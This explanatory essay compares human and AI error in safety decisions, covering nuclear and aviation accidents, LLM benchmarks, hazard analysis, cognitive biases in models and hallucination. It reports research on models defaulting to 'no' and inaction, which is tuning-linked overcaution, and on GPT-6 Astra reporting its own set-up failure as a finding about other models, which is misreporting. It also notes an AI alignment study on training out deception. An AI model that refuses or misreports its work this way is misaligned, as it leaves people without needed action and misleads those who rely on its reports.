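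*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the accident to operator error coupled with unclear control-panel signals. In terms of the crew's five stages, the operators noticed the alarms and carried out their chosen actions correctly, but they misdiagnosed the problem and then failed to correct the diagnosis.

### Errors that people catch

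Most such errors have less serious consequences. All seven Halden crews that started the emergency cooling too late still started it before the core would have been damaged. Most of the analysts had expected a much higher rate of second failures, because standard methods assume that one error makes the next more likely. But the plant's condition kept changing after the first mistake, which gave the crews new information. When there is time to reconsider, an estimate for a single decision can therefore overstate the chance of an accident.

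The same kind of relief valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, with a similarly misleading rise in the pressuriser's water level. The operators there worked out the cause in about 20 minutes and closed the backup valve. The reactor was at low power, and its core was not damaged. The incident does not appear in any count of accidents, and its lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

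People can also act when no procedure exists. In 1989 an engine failure on United Airlines Flight 232 destroyed all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to move the control surfaces. Designers had thought this too unlikely to plan for. The crew, helped by an instructor travelling as a passenger, steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. Conventional automation could not have done this because nobody had written a rule for that situation.

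Freedom to improvise can also lead to accidents. At Chernobyl in 1986, as Xiao and colleagues recount, operators violated safety protocols and misjudged the reactor's stability. A designer who stops operators from departing from the rules prevents some accidents of that kind but also some rescues like Flight 232, and no HRA data set gives a reliable estimate of how many rescues are lost for each accident prevented.

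### Do people cause most accidents?

Writers on safety often attribute most accidents to human error, but Xiao and colleagues argue that this label tends to hide how systems fail. They report estimates that human error causes 50 to 90 per cent of accidents, depending on the industry, and a figure from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that attributes 94 per cent of road crashes to drivers.

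The distillation column shows that the percentage of accidents involving human error does not measure how often operators fail. In the older plant, which has no automatic shutdown, a fire happens only if the operator and the relief valve both fail, so human error and a broken relief valve would each play a part in 100 per cent of the fires. Yet the operator would stop nine overfillings in ten, and removing the operator without a replacement would lead to ten times as many fires.

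The 94 per cent figure has a similar weakness. The survey behind it recorded the last failure before each crash, and the agency cautioned that this was not meant to be read as the cause. If a driver brakes too late on a badly marked bend, the figure counts the late braking but not the poor road markings.

Critics of the label prefer the psychologist James Reason's distinction, also described by Xiao and colleagues, between active failures, which are mistakes at the controls, and latent conditions. A latent condition is a weakness already present in the design, training or organisation, where somebody could have found it beforehand. The indicator light at Three Mile Island was a latent condition. Replacing the operators would have left it in place for the next crew, while a light that showed the valve's real position would have helped everybody who worked there. The Halden experiment also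 supports the critics, because half of a group of licensed crews failed after losing one set of readings, which individual carelessness explains poorly.

However, designers and managers are people too, so tracing an accident to a latent condition often moves the human error to an earlier date. Even with perfect displays, operators would still make mistakes, since SPAR-H's nominal error rate of one in 100 already assumes decent conditions. That rate is too high for some tasks, and a machine may do better. But accident reports record only the overfillings that operators miss, and a company that wants to replace its operators also needs to know how many they stop.

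## Which parts of the reasoning does AI do better than people, and which worse?

In many prediction tasks, a simple formula matches or beats a trained expert. The psychologist Paul Meehl showed this in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a review of about 20 studies that compared the two on questions such as which students would get good grades and which prisoners would break parole. The formula did at least as well as the expert in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the counting method, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. Formulas kept their advantage even when the experts were more experienced.

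The main reason is consistency. A formula gives each cue the same weight every time, while an expert may rely heavily on the maintenance history one day and hardly look at it the next. In the example of the crews estimating the column's level, variance made up 25 of the mean squared error of 125. A formula that always returned the crews' average would remove that 25, even though it would contain no knowledge that the crews lack. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this idea by fitting a formula to the past diagnoses of each of 29 psychologists. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.

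Meehl also pointed out that a formula can fail when its inputs omit a rare but decisive fact. Suppose a formula predicts, correctly most weeks, that a certain man will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday will predict better than the formula, which has no input for broken legs. The same problem arises on the column when a technician leaves the gauge isolated after maintenance. A classifier that receives only sensor readings will miss this. An LLM can read the maintenance note, but it weighs cues less consistently than a formula, so it loses some of the advantage that Meehl found.

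### Recall, mathematics and attention

An LLM processes more text in training than any engineer could read, and with a search tool it can also work through a company's own files. Nuclear organisations already use LLMs to search and sort reports of past incidents, according to Andreas Bye's *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), a paper from the Halden project in Norway. The operators at Three Mile Island might have learned about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse from this kind of search. Bye sees few regulatory concerns while engineers do such work offline and have time to check the results. If the same system advised operators during an emergency, he would want it assessed like any other part of the control loop.

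AI's lead is clearest in formal reasoning. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that had been open for decades. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports that the company's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. In 30 hours it formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. OpenAI puts its GPT-6 Astra model at 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. When that tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent, as QbitAI (2026) recounts in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

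A model this good at mathematics should easily be able to check the logic of a shutdown system, but it will still get the level wrong if it reasons correctly from a wrong gauge reading.

Software also sustains attention better than people because it does not tire as they do. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Bye suggests that an LLM could filter alarms, since floods of alarms have troubled control rooms for decades. The LLM would still have to pick out the alarms that matter.

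### Cues, causes and unfamiliar problems

Picking out what matters often means combining several weak signs. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five LLMs on 60 scenarios with readings from several sensors. When one sensor had passed its limit, the models were almost always right. When several readings were raised but each was still under its own limit, none of the models gave a precautionary warning. A formula that added up the readings would handle these cases easily, though ordinary alarms with a separate limit for each sensor would not have gone off either. The models were old or small ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, so the result does not describe the best models of late 2026. It is mainly useful as a warning that an LLM does not automatically have the strengths of Meehl's formulas.

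Newer models can still confuse a fault in the instrument with a fact about the world, the same problem the night crew had with the two gauges. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to run on other AI models. Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Astra is good at mathematics, but avoiding this error didn't require any. An experienced researcher who saw a fifth of the runs come back empty would suspect the set-up first.

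People often learn a lasting lesson from a single incident. Epoch AI had models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that there was little evidence they improved with experience. New versions of the models, however, improve quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its base difficulty. So most of the learning seems to happen when a developer trains the next model. This helps safety engineers, who can test a fixed version and expect it to stay the same. But the installed model may learn nothing from a near miss unless somebody includes the report in its input.

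The evidence on how well AI handles novel problems is mixed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. In tests by the Arc Prize Foundation, which created the games, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a powerful harness (the software and tools around the model) and 63 per cent with the standard one (Fortune, 2026). Any assessment of how well an AI would cope with an unfamiliar plant upset therefore has to specify the tools as well as the model.

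AI did much worse on a longer task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models from earlier in 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a new technique for training AI. They compared the results with the improvement that human researchers had achieved in a recent paper, which neither model had seen. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human researchers' improvement, after an adjustment for its slower method, and seems to have done so by copying earlier techniques.

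### Epoch AI's own work

These tests each measure one ability, but most jobs need several together. Epoch AI therefore gave models 11 tasks from its own work, including planning research, analysing data, designing graphics and drafting short articles. Its staff graded the results by hand against the requirements they would apply to an employee. A score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

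A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. This gap is a good reason to test a model on the job it will do.

Several weaknesses recurred. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may be poor at catching their own errors. In the October round, the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as programming than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. For instance, Fable 5.1 had many samples of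 Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read.

The result "none on any task" understates AI's ability for two reasons. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and removing tasks that AI can do biases the result towards failure. The all-or-nothing standard also hides partial success, such as two Claude models reaching the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. AI has also improved quickly at other paid work. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026.

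The remaining gaps are also getting harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the new model expert at most intellectual work on a computer but "jagged", and writes that its shortcomings are no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts. That is good news for most users, but perhaps less so for a control-room supervisor, because a made-up valve number is easier to catch than a sensible report that stresses the wrong finding.

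### Searching a plant for hazards

Hazard analysis draws on nearly all of these abilities, above all noticing what is missing. One common method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), is a guide-word search used in process plants. Another, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the actions that control the plant. For the action "close the feed valve", analysts ask when it would be dangerous not to close the valve, to close it needlessly, to close it too early or too late, or to reopen it too soon.

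*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects results from several teams that gave hazard analysis tasks to LLMs. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64 per cent of the responses. Qi and colleagues tested four models on HAZOP and judged only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios valid. In a study of STPA by Charalampidou and colleagues, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. These studies predate the models of late 2026, and current rates are probably better.

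The measurements themselves have a flaw that newer models would not fix. They give the share of a model's output that was correct but don't count the hazards it missed. Suppose the column has 50 real hazards and a model lists 40, of which 30 are real. Its output is 75 per cent correct, yet it has missed 20 of the real hazards, or 40 per cent. The ten invented hazards waste an engineer's afternoon, but the plant is left without protection against the 20 that were missed. Nobody can calculate the share missed exactly, because nobody has a complete list of the real hazards. Siddique points out that some failures come to light only in an accident years later, and that five experienced engineers will draw five different diagrams of how the same system can fail.

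The next best thing is to compare a model's analysis with what professionals wrote about the same system. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine leading LLMs with 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. The models often described plausible hazards, but their main failure at this stage was to omit details of the situation that made the hazard serious. Such omissions are easy to miss when the description is fluent.

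They did much worse at rating the risk. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, engineers rate how severe the harm would be (1 to 3), how often the situation arises (1 to 4) and how hard it would be for the driver to prevent the harm (1 to 3). The standard's table amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, the strictest category, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs no special safety measures. If engineers rate a car braking hard by itself on a motorway as 3, 4 and 3, the brakes must meet category D. If an analyst changes the last number to 2 because they think most drivers would cope, the requirement drops to C.

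The best model scored 0.261 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and counts every category equally. Blind guessing among five equally common categories would score about 0.2. Arithmetic is unlikely to explain the low score, since models that prove theorems can certainly add three small numbers. Wu and colleagues traced the major failures to the third rating, which depends on what a startled driver can do in a second or two. Some of the gap between the models' answers and the engineers' may be ordinary disagreement between experts, and having a second team of engineers rate the same cases would show how much.

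LLMs also differ from experts when they rate cybersecurity risks. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models with senior specialists on 18 questions. The models' ratings rose and fell roughly with the specialists' but were consistently lower. The specialists' ratings are also opinions, so this does not prove that the models were wrong. A company can correct a consistent difference fairly easily by raising all the ratings by the same amount, but it can't correct a missing hazard that way.

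For now, an LLM seems more useful for adding hazards to an engineer's list than for rating them or confirming that the list is complete.

### Why the profile is so uneven

One explanation is that AI gets good at whatever is easy to check. Developers can have a model attempt millions of mathematical or programming problems, grade the answers automatically and reinforce what worked. They can't automatically grade whether a list of hazards is complete. Another explanation is that AI does well on whatever resembles its training data. Under either explanation, AI should struggle with hazard analysis, because the answers are hard to check and, as Siddique notes, companies keep their incident records private for fear of lawsuits, which limits the training data. Testing one explanation against the other requires tasks for which they predict different results.

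| | Much like the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Basic charts: usually acceptable at the first try | Open theorems: proved. ARC-AGI-3: 63 or 99.9 per cent. New training technique: 15 per cent of the human gain |
| **Hard to check** | Graphic design with many examples: too cluttered | Risk ratings for a particular car: poor |

Ease of checking fits these results better than the availability of examples does, since nobody had published a proof of the open theorems for a model to copy, whereas examples of good graphic design are everywhere. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also supports this explanation. In that study, AI agents looked for ways to train faults such as deception out of a model, with public tests to measure success. The agents' best methods beat those of 28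 experienced researchers, and starting from the researchers' ideas did not help the agents.

The agents' failure to invent a training technique is harder to explain, because they could measure their progress there too. Unfamiliarity does not explain it either, since Owen and Bye repeated the task with newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training, and these still fell short of its result. The standard of comparison may matter more, because Chen's researchers had at most eight hours, while Owen and Bye compared their agents with a finished research project. Long projects also involve many decisions that no score covers, such as when to abandon an idea.

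If ease of checking is the main cause, AI should improve soonest at the parts of a safety decision that developers can grade, such as diagnosing the column's alarm. A simulator always has the true level, so a developer could train a model on thousands of simulated nights with drifting gauges and blocked outlets, and grade every diagnosis automatically. The model would then be well practised, but only in the faults that the simulator's designers included.

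## Does AI share the cognitive biases of people?

LLMs share some human biases, especially anchoring. An LLM trained on thousands of simulated alarms might diagnose them well but still, as people often do, give weight to something irrelevant, such as the outgoing supervisor's complaint about a gauge on a different column. Recent models avoid other biases that affect most people, and on a few they tend in the opposite direction.

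### Seven biases in people

Psychologists have described dozens of cognitive biases, and seven of them are highly relevant to safety decisions. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran the classic experiments on anchoring, framing and conjunctions in the 1970s and early 1980s. The other findings below come from Peter Wason (confirmation, 1960), David Eddy (base rates, 1982), Baruch Fischhoff (hindsight, 1975), and Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (omission, 1990).

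| Bias | Example in a plant | Classic finding in people |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: a number seen earlier pulls an estimate towards it | An operator who has just read "60" on another tank guesses this level too close to 60 | A wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65. People then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations at 25 after seeing 10, and 45 after seeing 65 |
| Framing: equivalent descriptions lead to different choices | A manager accepts a valve that "works nine times in ten" but rejects one that "fails one time in ten" | 72 per cent chose to save 200 of 600 people for certain over a gamble, but only 22 per cent did when the wording was "400 people will die" |
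| Confirmation bias: seeking or favouring evidence for an existing belief | A crew that suspects the gauge checks its repair record but not the outlet valve | Asked to discover the rule behind 2, 4, 6, people mostly tested examples that fitted their own guess |
| Base-rate neglect: ignoring how common something is | A crew treats a warning as 90 per cent certain although overfilling is rare | Most doctors put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at about 75 per cent, when it was about 8 |
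| Conjunction error: rating two things together as likelier than one of them alone | An analyst rates "the pump stops and the column overfills" as likelier than "the column overfills" | Most people thought Linda, a politically active woman, was likelier to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller |
| Hindsight bias: overestimating how predictable a known outcome was | Investigators who know about the fire conclude that the crew should have foreseen it | People who knew how a historical conflict ended rated that ending as more probable than people who did not |
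| Omission bias: judging harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting | A supervisor lets a doubtful unit run because an accident during a shutdown would feel like their own doing | Many people refused a vaccine that would kill fewer children than the disease it prevented |

Base-rate neglect can mislead a crew about how likely a warning is to be real. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of overfilling columns and 10 per cent of healthy ones, and one column in 100 is overfilling. Out of 10,000 columns checked, 100 are overfilling, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy columns. Only 90 of the 1,080 warnings, or 8.3 per cent, are real.

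People do much better on such problems when the numbers are given as counts instead of percentages. According to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), counts can also reduce or eliminate conjunction errors, but money and feedback don't help much unless the problem is made simpler.

Some conjunction errors may be noise. Costello and Watts (2012) argue in *Surprisingly Rational* that people follow the laws of probability but add random error to each estimate. Suppose a crew's estimates average 50 per cent for "the alarm is real" and 49 per cent for "the alarm is real and the outlet is blocked", and each estimate varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. The crew will then rate the conjunction as more likely about 44 per cent of the time. Averaging 100 independent estimates of each probability before comparing them would cut this to about 8 per cent, but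 it would not remove the error that Linda's description encourages. In some of Tversky and Kahneman's cases, more than 80 per cent of people made the error, which is more than noise alone would produce.

### How researchers measure a bias in a model

Researchers give the model two versions of the same decision problem, which differ only in a feature that should not affect the answer. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 tests of this sort, covering 30 biases. The model chooses from a numbered scale, and Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores the shift in its choices as follows:

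s = k(T − C) ÷ (n − 1)

T is the mean choice with the manipulation, C is the mean choice without it, and n is the number of options. The value of k is +1 if the human bias would push choices up the scale and −1 if it would push them down.

Suppose a model uses an 11-point scale to rate how likely the gauge is to be faulty. Its mean rating is 4 without the supervisor's complaint and 6 with it. The human bias would also raise the rating, so k is +1 and the score is (6 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.2. A score of zero means the complaint made no difference on average. A negative score means the complaint shifted the model's rating in the opposite direction to people's, which is still a bias because the complaint should not have changed the rating.

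### Anchoring, framing and longer thinking

Many recent LLMs can reason at length before they answer. If human biases come from quick intuition, as many psychologists think, more reasoning should reduce them in models too. Kraishan tested this with 30 short written scenarios, five for each of six biases. Seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen responded to them under different limits on reasoning length, in 12,350 calls.

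All seven models showed anchoring in the human direction, with an average score of 0.163. The average framing score was −0.336, opposite to the human direction. Scores for confirmation bias, loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains) and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan) were also opposite to the human direction in every model, but each bias was tested with only five vignettes, too few to establish this.

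More reasoning did not reliably reduce any of the biases. Models with reasoning switched on were slightly more biased than comparable models without it, but the difference of 0.031 could easily be due to chance. Most of the models also did not reason for long. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens, of which Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 on average and GPT-5.1 only 118. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model often ignored the limit, but still averaged no more than about 1,600. All seven models are now out of date, so the study does not show how an hour of reasoning would affect the biases of a current model.

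The result for loss aversion also raises a doubt about the score itself. Loss aversion had the largest average reversal, −0.586, and Kraishan suggests that a model that picked the option with the best average outcome would produce this pattern. But if the two versions of a vignette differed only in irrelevant ways, such a model would choose the same option in both and score zero. If the suggestion is right, the two versions differ in a relevant way, and the score counts sensible choices as bias.

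In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models using 220 scenario templates and collected 2.8 million answers. The models gave answers consistent with a human bias in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of cases. Larger models were usually less biased. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9 per cent, but increased the tendency to blame behaviour on a person's character.

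These percentages are not error rates. Knipper and colleagues did not compare each answer with the same model's answer to a neutral version, and some of the answers they count as biased are defensible. In one example, the model chooses between a sure 100 coins and a gamble that is worth 150 on average but might lose 50. They count taking the sure 100 as biased, though a plant manager might consider it prudent. In another example, the model chooses between a surgeon with an 11 per cent death rate and one with an 83 per cent success rate. Choosing the second is clearly wrong, because more of that surgeon's patients die. The study also had no human group, so it cannot show whether models are more biased than people.

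### Where models err less than people

Early LLMs readily made the conjunction error. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) found that GPT-3 gave the usual wrong answer to the Linda problem. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri et al., 2023), GPT-3.5 chose the conjunction in 18 of 20 trials of a similar problem, compared with 10 of 20 for people.

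Later models do better, but a correct answer to the Linda problem proves little because the problem was probably in their training data. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) used less familiar questions in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, 553 Americans had estimated the chances of results such as "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri". The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5, each time giving it the age, sex, education and home state of one participant.

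People made a conjunction error in 58.5 per cent of these judgements and GPT-5 in 18.8 per cent. In more than a third of the human errors, people rated the combination as more likely than either event alone, a severe error that GPT-5 almost never made. The probabilities GPT-5 gave for Trump winning a state and for Biden winning it added up to almost exactly 100 per cent, while people's totals were off by 25 points on average. Imannezhad and colleagues had asked GPT-5 for first impressions and let it see only its last seven answers, to mimic human memory. It might have done better without those restrictions.

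Consistent probabilities can still be wrong. Suppose a model gives a 95 per cent chance that the gauge is faulty and a 5 per cent chance that the column is filling. Those probabilities are consistent because they add up to 100 per cent, even if the column is about to overflow.

Early LLMs could already use base rates. GPT-3 got a standard base-rate problem about right, though it failed the Linda problem. In a study described by PsyPost, a psychology news site, GPT-4 calculated the chance of disease from a screening test almost perfectly, for both common and rare diseases. But it also showed severe hindsight bias, judging a treatment inappropriate in 85 per cent of cases when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well. GPT-4 is an old model, but anyone who uses an LLM to review past incidents should check for this bias, perhaps by removing the outcome from the report before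 asking whether the crew acted reasonably.

### Omission bias and the habit of answering "no"

LLMs have shown a stronger omission bias than people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several LLMs with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When following a moral rule conflicted with achieving the best overall result, the models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing. In further experiments, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Cheung told 404 Media that people do not show this preference for "no".

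Doing nothing is sometimes right, so a cautious adviser is not necessarily biased. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, therefore ask about each situation twice, changing the default outcome. In a plant, one version might be "The unit is running. Will you shut it down?" and the other "The unit will shut down in five minutes. Will you cancel the shutdown?" An adviser who wants the unit off should answer yes and then no, and one who wants it running should answer no and then yes. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias, because the adviser leaves things alone whatever the result, and two yeses as action bias.

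Researchers wrote 218 pairs of moral dilemmas and tested eight models on them. The rate of omission bias ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for the small model Gemma 3 12B, with an average of 30 per cent. In all three model families that allowed a comparison of sizes, the larger model was less biased. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered yes to both questions in 23 per cent of cases, which makes its low rate less impressive. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of five further models tested, had a rate of 18 per cent.

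Two features of the test make these rates hard to interpret. First, Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagree, and the average rate on a random selection from their pool was 17 per cent. Second, "no" means inaction in both versions of every dilemma, so a model that habitually answers "no" would appear to have omission bias. A third question to which "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let the shutdown go ahead?", would help to distinguish that habit from omission bias.

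An AI adviser in a control room might answer "no" too often out of habit or because it prefers inaction. A designer can work around the habit by offering named options, such as "shut down" and "keep running". Rewording the question will not fix a preference for inaction, which would lead the adviser to dismiss alarms, the error that safety engineers fear most.

### Where the biases come from

LLMs learn from text written by people, so human biases in that text are an obvious source of bias in the models. Anchoring may come from this first stage of training. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) examined six small, older models, including GPT-2, which was never trained as a chatbot. The study measured the probability that each model gave to every percentage from 0 to 100, rather than collecting answers. A higher number in the prompt mostly shifted these probabilities towards higher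 percentages, though the size of the shift varied widely between models. A system trained to continue text would plausibly favour numbers close to those already in the text.

The preference for inaction and for "no" seems to come from the tuning companies use to turn models into helpful, well-behaved chatbots. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after this tuning and concluded that it was the likely cause. A developer who rewards a model for declining harmful requests could easily teach it that "no" is usually the safer answer.

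Tuning might also explain the reversed biases in Kraishan's study. Kraishan suggests, as one possible reading of the results, that developers have trained models to avoid familiar human errors and the models have overcorrected. Testing each model on the same vignettes before and after tuning would check this directly.

### Telling a model not to be biased

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt, but the results are mixed. Kraishan told models to restate every number in the question before answering. This lowered anchoring on all five vignettes, but by less than a tenth on average, and the improvement was not quite statistically significant.

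Lee and colleagues tried four kinds of instruction against omission bias. The table gives average percentages for their eight models.

| Instruction | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30 | 6 | 64 |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 14 | 14 | 72 |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 21 | 11 | 68 |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40 | 5 | 54 |
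| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57 | 1 | 42 |

The last two instructions made the bias worse, even though arguing the opposite is a standard technique for reducing bias in people. Lee and colleagues think that a model that commits early to inaction then uses the extra reasoning to defend it. This fits the table, since both helpful instructions put the reasoning before any answer. But those two also raised the rate of action bias, so part of the apparent improvement came from replacing one bias with another. Individual models also differed from the average. Stating a principle first cut omission bias in most models but raised it from 49 to 90 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

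Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, also found that instructions can backfire. Their debiasing prompts greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose whichever option came first in a list, but lowered accuracy on judgement tasks such as anchoring by 4.4 per cent. They then identified a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished prompts encouraging a mental shortcut from prompts discouraging it. Subtracting this pattern while the models were running reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent. However, one of the two models they altered lost up to 19 percentage points on tests of general ability. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of most leading models do not have.

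The most recent evidence comes from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), which used six test set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of a single answer in tests of anchoring, hindsight, base rates, conjunctions and preference for the status quo. Jhang published 45 predictions before the main data collection, to rule out choosing the best results afterwards, and only 11 came true. Only one effect, an increase in error, was larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as meaningful.

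Averaging removes noise only if the estimates are independent, and when a model writes five estimates in one response, the earlier ones can influence the later ones. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol put the chance that a keen birdwatcher was both a truck driver and a member of a birdwatching club at 2 per cent when asked once, and its five estimates averaged 1.925 per cent. In Jhang's later experiments, asking for weights raised the error on base-rate problems by 2.75 percentage points, while having the model write out the calculation brought the error close to its minimum. A designer who wants good probabilities from an LLM should therefore have it write out the calculation, or use ordinary software to do the calculation.

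### From vignettes to real decisions

A model's score on vignettes is a weak guide to what it will do at work, partly because small changes in presentation can alter its answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change the answers, and concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of LLMs do not stand. An operator's typed question differs from a vignette by much more than a label, so the model's answers may differ too.

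The bias score also doesn't measure how a bias affects decisions. Suppose a crew shuts the unit down whenever the adviser rates the danger at 5 or more out of 10. An irrelevant remark that lowers the rating from 6 to 4 would prevent a shutdown, while one that lowers it from 9 to 7 would produce the same bias score without changing the decision. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* adds that people rely on many of these shortcuts because they often work, so removing a bias may not improve decisions. For example, an operator who recognises a drifting gauge at once is using such a shortcut.

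Negotiation is closer to real conduct than answering a single question. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of LLMs bargain over second-hand goods. Telling the seller to open with a high price left buyers with worse deals in all four main models tested. Warning the buyer about the tactic recovered only between a sixth and a half of the loss. The high opening price affected reasoning models less, contrary to Kraishan's result. The two studies may measure different things, because an opening price gives the buyer some information about what the seller hopes to get, whereas a true anchor gives none. Reasoning may help a model bargain without making it immune to irrelevant numbers.

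Engineers at a plant could measure the bias in the decision that matters to them. They would run the model through simulated alarms, include the supervisor's irrelevant complaint in half of the handover notes, and compare the number of missed overfillings and needless shutdowns in each half. If the complaint doubled the rate of missed overfillings from 2 to 4 per cent, they would need about 1,100 runs with a real overfilling in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. The Halden researchers had 14 crews, so they could not have run such a large test on people, but an LLM could complete it in days.

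## Which errors are characteristic of AI rather than of people?

AI systems also make errors that a trained operator rarely makes, such as quoting a nonexistent page of the maintenance manual. Most come from how developers train and grade the systems. Nearly every type of AI error resembles one that people make, but the human error often needs a different remedy.

### Fabricated statements

An LLM sometimes states something false in the same fluent style that it uses for facts, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to a student guessing in an exam. Most tests of LLMs give one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can raise the score and never lowers it. If a wrong answer cost *k* marks instead, a guess with probability *p* of being right would on average be worth:

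p − k(1 − p)

Guessing would then raise the expected score only when *p* was above k ÷ (1 + k), which is 50 per cent if a wrong answer loses one mark and 90 per cent if it loses nine. A heavy penalty would suit a control room, because a false diagnosis can do far more harm than "I don't know".

Training LLMs on people's ratings of their answers can make the problem worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no LLM can avoid hallucination on every possible input. This limit matters less to a plant, which needs reliable answers about a limited number of valves and gauges.

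The best models have improved a great deal in a year. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a later version of the test without the questions that had become too easy.

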